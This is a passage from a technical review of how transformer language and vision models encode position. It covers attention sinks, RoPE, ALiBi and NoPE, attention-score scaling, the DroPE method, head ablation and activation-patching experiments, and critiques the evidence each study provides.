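| LLaMA2-7B | RoPE | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | RoPE | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, January 2026) presents maps from a similar test. On a text of repeated tokens, such as "the the the", GPT-2's attention stayed focused on the first token. Llama 2, which uses RoPE, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, lost this focus, and their attention became uniform except for a decline with distance.

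The result for RoPE and ALiBi follows mathematically because identical tokens have identical hidden states in every layer of these models. In an ALiBi head, all the content scores in a row are then equal, so a token $d$ places back gets a weight proportional to $e^{-m_h d}$. With a slope of 1/256, the oldest of 64 tokens gets 78 per cent as much weight as the newest, while with a slope of 1/2 it gets practically none. One could draw BLOOM's map from the slopes alone, so the map contains no information about what BLOOM learned. The RoPE map depends on learned queries and keys, but it only shows how attention varies with distance for that one token.

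The bright column is missing because the model has 64 equal sinks instead of one, though the map is easy to misread as showing none. In ordinary text, the first token is the only one whose hidden state contains nothing from other tokens, and a RoPE model can use this to recognise it. In a repeated text, the other tokens only average copies of themselves, so they look just like the first. Gu and colleagues explain that all the tokens then have the extremely large hidden-state entries that normally mark the sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) also links RoPE to the difficulty of telling the first token from its copies.

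In ordinary text, RoPE and ALiBi put position information into the hidden states, where later layers could use it. When the words differ, uneven attention weights produce different averages at different positions, and the causal mask adds further differences. Haviv and colleagues' probes could predict token positions from the hidden states of an ALiBi model. Fu and colleagues infer that RoPE and ALiBi make only the attention weights sensitive to position, which holds for a text of one repeated token but not for ordinary text.

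OpenAI's GPT-OSS is an interesting exception, because it uses RoPE but kept its sink on repeated tokens. Each of its heads has a learned number $b$ in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The weights in a row add up to less than 1. If every score equals $b$, the total is 1/2 for the first token, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third. For identical tokens, the head's output is this total times their shared value, so their hidden states differ after one layer, and later layers can pick out the first token. Fu and colleagues attribute the surviving sink to small differences that $b$ creates between the weights of identical tokens. But in the first layer, $b$ scales all the weights in a row equally, so the position information comes from the row's total.

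### GPT-2's focus on the first token

A map of GPT-2 can't show whether its sink depends on the first word or the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, answered this for the 124-million-parameter version by changing parts of the model. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's score equally for all queries. The sink arises in three steps:

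1. The model adds the position vector for position 1 to the first token's embedding.
2. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns this into a vector with three extremely large entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. In later layers, the key matrices turn those entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The first token then gets a high score from every token.

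Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. They measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position, in layers 4 to 11. Uniform attention would give 0.034.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
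| Position vector 1 replaced with position vector 2 | 0.017 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| Three large entries blocked from the keys | 0.367 |
| Three random entries blocked from the keys | 0.563 |

Which word comes first makes almost no difference to the attention weight on the first position, but replacing that position's vector pushes the weight below the uniform level. This also explains why GPT-2's attention sink persists when tokens are repeated. The three steps don't fully explain the sink, though, because the first position still gets over seven times the uniform weight without the query biases.

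The explanation doesn't apply to other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also appear in models that lack query biases, feed-forward networks or position encodings. Gu and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their position encodings and found sinks in 20 per cent of heads with NoPE, 18 per cent with RoPE and 33 per cent with learned vectors. A bright first column therefore doesn't show whether a model has a position encoding, or which kind.

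### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Researchers have debated since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output. For many texts, they could also construct a very different set of weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

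Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's attention weights can't be set independently for each text, so weights constructed one text at a time prove little. They found it harder to train a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention. They also made the attention weights uniform and retrained the rest of the network. This hardly reduced accuracy on some datasets, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

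Neither paper settles whether attention weights explain a prediction, partly because an "explanation" can mean the only possible account or one reasonable account among several. Jain and Wallace's results count against the first sense, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's allow for the second. Barbero and colleagues still described the question as open in 2024.

The dispute affects some claims about position more than others. An attention map can directly support the claim that a head attends to the previous token, because that claim describes what the head computes. The map alone can't establish that the model needs position information because the head attends to the previous token, which is a claim about the model's predictions.

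### Checking claims about position

A 24-layer model with eight heads per layer, like Irie and colleagues', has 192 heads. If 2 per cent of them looked positional on a given sentence only because of its words, that would be about four heads, and a figure could show just those. It is safer to score every head on many texts and report how many pass a fixed threshold, as Gu and colleagues did for sinks. The texts should also be the same length, because Gu and colleagues found that the share of sink heads tends to fall as texts get longer.

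Averaging over heads can hide variation, just as averaging over texts can. GPT-2's average weight of 0.563 on the first position could mean that every head puts about that much weight there, or that about 56 per cent of heads put all their weight there and the rest put none. A histogram of each head's weight on the first position would distinguish these cases.

In deeper layers, a column of the map stands for a mixture of tokens rather than a single word. Suppose the first layer keeps half of each token's state and replaces the other half with the uniform average of all visible tokens. The fourth token's new state is then 62.5 per cent its own and 12.5 per cent from each of the three earlier tokens. Even if this token attends only to itself in the second layer, over a third of its input still comes from the earlier tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020)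 proposes attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace weight back to the original tokens but ignores the size of the value vectors.

A token's value can matter more than its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, slightly less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) showed that BERT gives heavy weight to special separator tokens, which contribute little because their values are small.

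Sinks behave similarly. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. When Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key with a value of zero, the sink moved from the first token to that key in every head that had a sink, and the model's loss hardly changed. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so most of the weight on a sink is probably weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

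Random baselines are the check that papers most often leave out. An untrained model shows which patterns come from the causal mask and the initial weights. In Gu and colleagues' main training run, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, so training must have produced them. The shuffled text described earlier shows which patterns depend on word pairs such as "Barack Obama".

For some encodings, one can plot the position part of the score without choosing any text. In TUPE this part is the same for every sentence, and Ke and colleagues found five patterns among its 12 heads, including heads that favour nearby, previous or following positions. Fu and colleagues' model learns a number for each head and each distance up to 512 tokens. In the first layer these numbers fall roughly linearly with distance, as in ALiBi. In the upper layers they are positive for the nearest tokens, dip below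 zero within about ten tokens and return to zero by about 100. These plots show only a preference, which content can override. A position term of −1 cuts the exponential of a token's score to 37 per cent of its value, and a content score that is higher by 1 restores it.

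## Experiments that alter a trained model's attention

An attention map can't show whether a model's predictions depend on the pattern in it, so researchers also alter one part of a trained model and measure how its output changes. They have sharpened attention, removed RoPE, switched off single heads, and copied internal states from one run into another.

### Sharpening the attention of a NoPE model

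In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a causal NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens. It averaged 46.2 per cent on seven commonsense tests, compared with 46.1 for a RoPE model of the same design. A different team, Wang and colleagues, found a NoPE model of similar size 1.4 points behind in the AdaRoPE experiments. Wang, Ji and colleagues gave their NoPE model its own learning rate, which may have helped, but one run of each model isn't enough to be sure.

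The NoPE model failed past its training length. Its perplexity stayed low until about 2,400 tokens and then rose sharply, and its attention entropy, averaged over all heads, rose steeply at the same point. In the RoPE model, both rose slightly earlier, at about 2,250 tokens.

The maximum entropy grows by only 0.16 between 2,048 and 2,400 tokens, and softmax dilution is just as gradual, so neither explains the sudden jump. The jump suggests that small changes in one layer make the next layer's attention worse.

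Wang and colleagues then multiplied every attention score by the same number, without changing the model's weights. The table gives perplexities on books, including those for a version with a separate multiplier for each head. YaRN is a method for RoPE models that slows some of the rotations so that longer distances produce angles that occurred in training.

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
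|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491.4 | 488.5 | 599.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no further training | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 198.8 |
| NoPE, one multiplier per head, tuned for 8,000 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 721.7 |
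| NoPE, one multiplier per head, tuned for 18,000 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

A multiplier of 1.2 reduced the perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 326.9 to 16.0, close to its normal level. Larger multipliers helped with longer texts but hurt performance more on short ones.

The size of the best multiplier fits the arithmetic of dilution. In a text $s$ times as long, a key that leads equally scored rivals by $g$ needs about $\ln s$ more to keep its share of the weight, so the scores need a multiplier of

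$$1+\frac{\ln s}{g}$$

For a text twice as long and a lead of 3.5, the formula gives a multiplier of 1.2. Wang and colleagues searched for the best multiplier at each position up to 16,384 and found that it closely followed $1+0.40\ln s$, which is the same formula with a lead of 2.5.

Sharpening attention didn't fix the RoPE model. With multipliers from 0.8 to 1.4, its entropy still jumped at almost the same position, probably because longer distances produce rotations that didn't occur in training, which a multiplier can't undo. If so, the RoPE model's flat attention is a symptom of its failure, even though its entropy curve looks much like the NoPE model's.

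That negative result applies to changing a single multiplier without changing the rotations. In the AdaRoPE experiments, Wang and colleagues froze two RoPE models and trained only the rotation speeds and a scaling rule for each head on 100 books. At 64,000 tokens, eight times the original length, Llama-3-8B scored 51.9 on a set of retrieval and reasoning tests with these changes, compared with 12.8 with YaRN. The smaller model scored 15.8 at that length with both changes, 13.1 without the learned speeds and 10.0 without the learned scaling.

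### One multiplier for each head

The NoPE model has 22 layers with 32 heads each. Some heads keep an entropy of about 1 however long the text is, while many in the lower layers stay close to the maximum. Wang and colleagues therefore learned a separate multiplier for each of the 704 heads and froze everything else. They started from the best shared multiplier, trained for 200 steps on texts of the target length, and kept every multiplier at 1 or above.

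At 8,192 tokens, this reduced perplexity to 21.1, compared with 45.3 for the best shared multiplier. The version tuned for 18,000 tokens still worked at 16,384, but it raised perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 14.6 to 18.3. YaRN did better at both lengths without training. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, the NoPE model's score fell from 18.3 with a 2,048-token context to 17.0 with an 18,000-token context.

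Within each layer, the heads with sharper attention received larger multipliers. The formula above would give them smaller ones, since a head whose top key already has a large lead in score needs less scaling. But the formula assumes that every head must keep a fixed share of its weight on one key, and heads that summarise the whole text don't have to.

These experiments are good evidence that diluted attention contributes to the NoPE model's failure on long texts. Wang and colleagues changed only the attention scores, and the model recovered most of the performance it had lost at twice the training length. They claim only a correlation between flat attention and failure, which is fair for the entropy curves, but the multiplier experiment supports a stronger claim.

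The model predicted better with separate multipliers than with a shared one, even though its average attention entropy was higher. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader idea that flatter attention is worse. Prediction quality seems to depend on whether particular heads lose their focus.

When Wang and colleagues let multipliers fall below 1, so that some heads could spread their attention more evenly than before, perplexity at 16,384 tokens improved from 30.4 to 25.9. But the model's accuracy at finding a five-digit number hidden in a long text fell from 81 to 53 per cent. More even attention can evidently help a model predict the next word while making it harder to find a specific fact in the text.

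The reverse experiment would strengthen the causal case. Researchers could flatten selected heads on texts of ordinary length until their entropy matched the failing model's, then check whether perplexity rose by as much. Even then, the result would only help explain the failure on long texts. This NoPE model's attention worked well enough to match RoPE within 2,048 tokens, so its later failure can't be a direct result of having no position encoding.

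### Training with RoPE and then removing it

Gelberg and colleagues altered a model in a more drastic way by taking away an encoding it had learned to use. They trained a 494-million-parameter model with RoPE on 1,024-token texts, removed the rotations from every layer, and continued training at the same text length. They call the method DroPE. All the models below trained on 16 billion tokens in total:

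| Tokens trained with RoPE | Tokens trained without | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 billion | 23.77 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 22.42 |
| 14 billion | 2 billion | 21.73 |
| 16 billion | 0 | 21.72 |

The first three models end up with the same design, with no position encoding. A NoPE model of this size can therefore reach a perplexity of 21.73, but the model trained without an encoding from the start reached only 23.77. Since both can compute the same functions, the gap must come from how they learned. This is the best evidence so far that a causal model needs an explicit position encoding mainly as an aid to learning.

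The exact tie with RoPE is less certain. After removing RoPE, Gelberg and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.001, over three times the 0.0003 of the main run. A RoPE model or a NoPE model might also have improved with the same late increase in learning rate. Training both that way would show how much of the result depends on the order of training.

The result also doesn't establish why RoPE helps early on. It fits Gelberg and colleagues' theory that positional heads develop slowly without a position encoding, but it would fit any other early benefit equally well. One could test the theory by checking whether the diagonal and previous-token heads that formed under RoPE remain after it is removed.

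DroPE couldn't work for an ordinary bidirectional text model, because removing the position embeddings would make it permutation equivariant, whatever it had learned before. A causal model still has its mask, and during the further training it can learn to get word order from the mask instead.

### DroPE on longer texts

Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE in order to make models work on texts longer than those in training. They first tested the small models at 2,048 tokens, twice the training length, by hiding four numbers with labels in a collection of essays. The model had to return the numbers for several labels, the number for one label, or all the numbers that shared a label. These are the success rates over 500 trials, in per cent:

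| Model | Several labels | One label | Shared label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| RoPE with NTK scaling, a similar method | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RNoPE-SWA, a hybrid | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tasks. It beat NoPE by a large margin on the first task but by only 1.9 points on the third, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 trials.

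Gelberg and colleagues also applied Wang and colleagues' method to the DroPE model, tuning one multiplier for its attention scores on held-out texts of the target length. They describe doing this only for DroPE. Since Wang and colleagues had shown how much a multiplier helps a NoPE model, the comparison may understate how well a model trained with NoPE from the start can perform.

Gelberg and colleagues applied DroPE to SmolLM, a public model with 360 million parameters that had trained on 600 billion tokens with RoPE. Within 5 billion more tokens, the model recovered over 95 per cent of its former performance on six standard tests. After 120 billion, its average score was 53.4 per cent, up from 53.1 before DroPE. The gain may come from the extra training.

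The adjustment was also unstable at the highest learning rate, where training broke down and ended with a loss of 6.33. Normalising the queries and keys prevented this and lowered the final loss to 2.50. At lower learning rates, the removal worked without normalisation.

On the task of finding one hidden number, SmolLM with DroPE kept most of its accuracy at lengths where the RoPE methods lost theirs:

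| SmolLM version | 2 times training length | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK scaling | 29.8% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| YaRN | 48.3% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| DroPE | 74.9% | 55.0% | 52.2% |

DroPE's advantage was much smaller on more realistic tasks. On four tasks chosen from LongBench, it averaged 19.4, compared with 12.9 for YaRN and 13.9 for NTK scaling. Across all of LongBench, DroPE scored 13.8 and YaRN 13.1. If the scoring was the same, YaRN must have averaged slightly higher than DroPE on the other tasks.

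Gelberg and colleagues also applied DroPE to two larger models, with 20 billion tokens of further training each. They tested these on two question-answering tasks and one summarising task from LongBench:

| Model | Unchanged | NTK scaling | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-1.7B | 3.1 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.0 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 26.1 |

DroPE therefore works on a 7-billion-parameter model, which the small experiments couldn't show. But the DroPE model was trained on an extra 20 billion tokens, while the versions with NTK scaling and YaRN had no further training, so the extra training could explain part of the difference. A RoPE model trained on the same additional text would be a fairer comparison.

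### What slowing the rotations does to different heads

Gelberg and colleagues use another change to a trained model to explain YaRN's weakness. If the slowest pair of numbers in a RoPE head turns by at most 2 radians over the training length, it would reach 4 radians on a text twice as long, which is outside the range it covered in training. Halving its speed keeps it within 2 radians, but a token 1,000 places back now gets the angle that a token 500 places back had before.

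One experiment applied YaRN to the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and compared the model's attention before and after. A positional head, which depends on the fast rotations that YaRN barely changes, kept almost the same average attention pattern. In a head that matches tokens by content and uses the slow rotations, the attention weights around a hidden fact shifted substantially.

Averaged maps of positional heads would therefore make YaRN look harmless, and so would perplexity. In Gelberg and colleagues' tests, YaRN kept perplexity steady on long texts, but so did cutting off everything beyond the training length. With either method, the model could not retrieve facts from the distant part of the text.

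### Switching off one head at a time

In *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025), Gu, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that counted attention sinks, looked for the heads that process positional information. They trained small six-layer models on random sequences, each containing two special trigger words. The models had to predict roughly how far apart the triggers were, which required both identifying the triggers and locating them.

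With RoPE, the model reached 92.6 per cent accuracy. Gu and colleagues then set the output of each of its 96 heads to zero, one at a time. Removing one head in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 60 per cent, while removing any other head made almost no difference. An eight-layer model had the same pattern.

A single head could plausibly do this task because a RoPE score depends on both content and distance. Suppose the second trigger's score for the first is $5\cos(d/50)$, where $d$ is the distance between them, and its score for each of 99 other tokens is 0. The first trigger then gets an attention weight of 0.58 at a distance of 10 and 0.13 at a distance of 50. Later layers could estimate the distance from how much of the first trigger's value reaches the output.

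Such a head might not look positional in an averaged attention map, because the triggers appear in different places in each sequence. A diagonal or previous-token head might look far more positional even if removing it doesn't change accuracy.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the other heads needed RoPE. When they trained models with rotations in only one or two heads per layer, accuracy stayed close to its best. One head with access to distance is apparently enough for this task, so training does little to push the other heads to learn the same thing.

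The comparison with NoPE is much less useful. No single head stood out in the NoPE model, and Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the concentrated pattern is specific to RoPE. But the NoPE model hadn't learned the task. Its accuracy was only 3.5 per cent before they removed any heads, so removing one could hardly lower it, and the result doesn't show where the model handles position.

A second architecture, which gives every head both a rotated and an unrotated part, was a better control. It reached 88.3 per cent on the task, and no single head was essential. RoPE can therefore support this task without depending on any one head.

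The claim that the pattern is inherent to RoPE goes too far. The proof assumes that the leading head's advantage grows at every layer as the training signal passes backwards, which is the main thing it needs to establish. The location of the key head also varies. In some models with rotations in only a few heads, it was in the second or third layer, and adding position vectors to the embeddings spread the work more evenly across heads in the first layer.

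Setting a head to zero has two limitations. It removes everything the head does, including any part it plays in recognising the trigger words. Also, if two heads do the same job, removing only one may have no effect because the other still does it.

### Copying states between normal and scrambled images

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, from October 2026, addresses the first problem by changing only the position signal. The researchers studied trained image classifiers, some with added position vectors and some with RoPE. To measure how well a layer represents the layout of an image, they calculated a spatial score, which is 1 if patches that are closer together always have more similar hidden states and 0 if distance makes no difference.

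In one experiment, each image went through the model twice, once normally and once with the patch contents shuffled but the position signals left in place. Activation patching then copied the output of one component from the normal run into the shuffled run. If the spatial score recovers, that component carries information about the layout.

In the model with added vectors, copying the output of the first feed-forward network restored 80 to 83 per cent of the spatial score lost by the last layer. Attention maps could not have identified this component because they show only the attention step. In the RoPE model, the attention steps of several layers contributed. Copying the sixth layer's attention output had the clearest single effect, restoring 45 per cent of the score lost at that point.

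In the model with added vectors, copying the last layer's attention output restored nearly all the lost accuracy but little of the spatial structure. By that layer, attention has gathered the content the classifier needs, so this patch can correct the classifier's answer without restoring the layout.

Neighbouring patches of a photograph often look alike, so the copied states might have restored image content instead of position. To check this, the researchers copied states from a different image. The spatial score hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.73 in the model with added vectors, while accuracy fell from 48.3 to 0.6 per cent. Shuffling the positions of the copied states cut the spatial score to 0.26.

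The different image isn't a perfect control, because its neighbouring patches also look alike. A more convincing check used the average state at each position over many images, which doesn't carry the content of any one picture, and still gave a score of 0.56. Most of the recovery in this model therefore seems to come from position, though averages can also reflect common features of photographs, such as sky at the top.

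### Switching off rotations in image models

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* also describes switching off RoPE's rotations while leaving the rest of each attention head unchanged. With the rotations off in every layer, probes could no longer recover a patch's row or column. When they were off only in the first six of the twelve layers, the later layers rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the lost spatial structure.

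To find the heads responsible, the researchers kept the rotations of one head position at a time switched off in the last six layers as well. They first picked out the head with the largest effect on the spatial score in each model, and then measured accuracy:

| RoPE classifier | Normal accuracy | Loss from the chosen head, early rotations off | Loss from the same head, early rotations on |
|---|---|---|---|
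| ViT-B, first version | 84.6% | 4.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-B, second version | 83.9% | 5.7 points | 0.4 points |
| ViT-S | 81.3% | 7.6 points | 1.2 points |

With the early rotations off, losing the chosen head reduced accuracy more than losing any other head in all three models. If the spatial score did not predict accuracy, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 864. Applying rotations for the wrong positions to that head reduced accuracy about as much as removing its rotations, so the drop comes from missing position information, not just from an unfamiliar kind of input.

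In a normal run, however, these heads hardly mattered. Removing the rotations from any one head in the last six layers of the first ViT-B lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points, while removing all the model's rotations lowered it from 84.6 to 38.8 per cent. Gu and colleagues' small models, by contrast, had a single essential head. A real image classifier seems to have several ways to recover position, so a search that removes one head at a time would greatly underestimate how much the classifier needs those heads together.

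Attention maps would have been a poor way to find the heads that rebuild position. In all four RoPE models, the top two rebuilding heads attended to nearer patches, and with lower entropy, than the two heads most important for building the positional structure initially, though one might expect rebuilding heads to attend far across the image. Some of these differences were tiny, and neither distance nor entropy explains what the rebuilding heads compute.

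Probes can mislead in a similar way. One classifier used both added position vectors and RoPE. When its rotations were switched off, a probe on an early layer identified a patch's exact position 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent with them on, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. The hidden states still contained the positions, but the later layers had learned to use them through the rotations.
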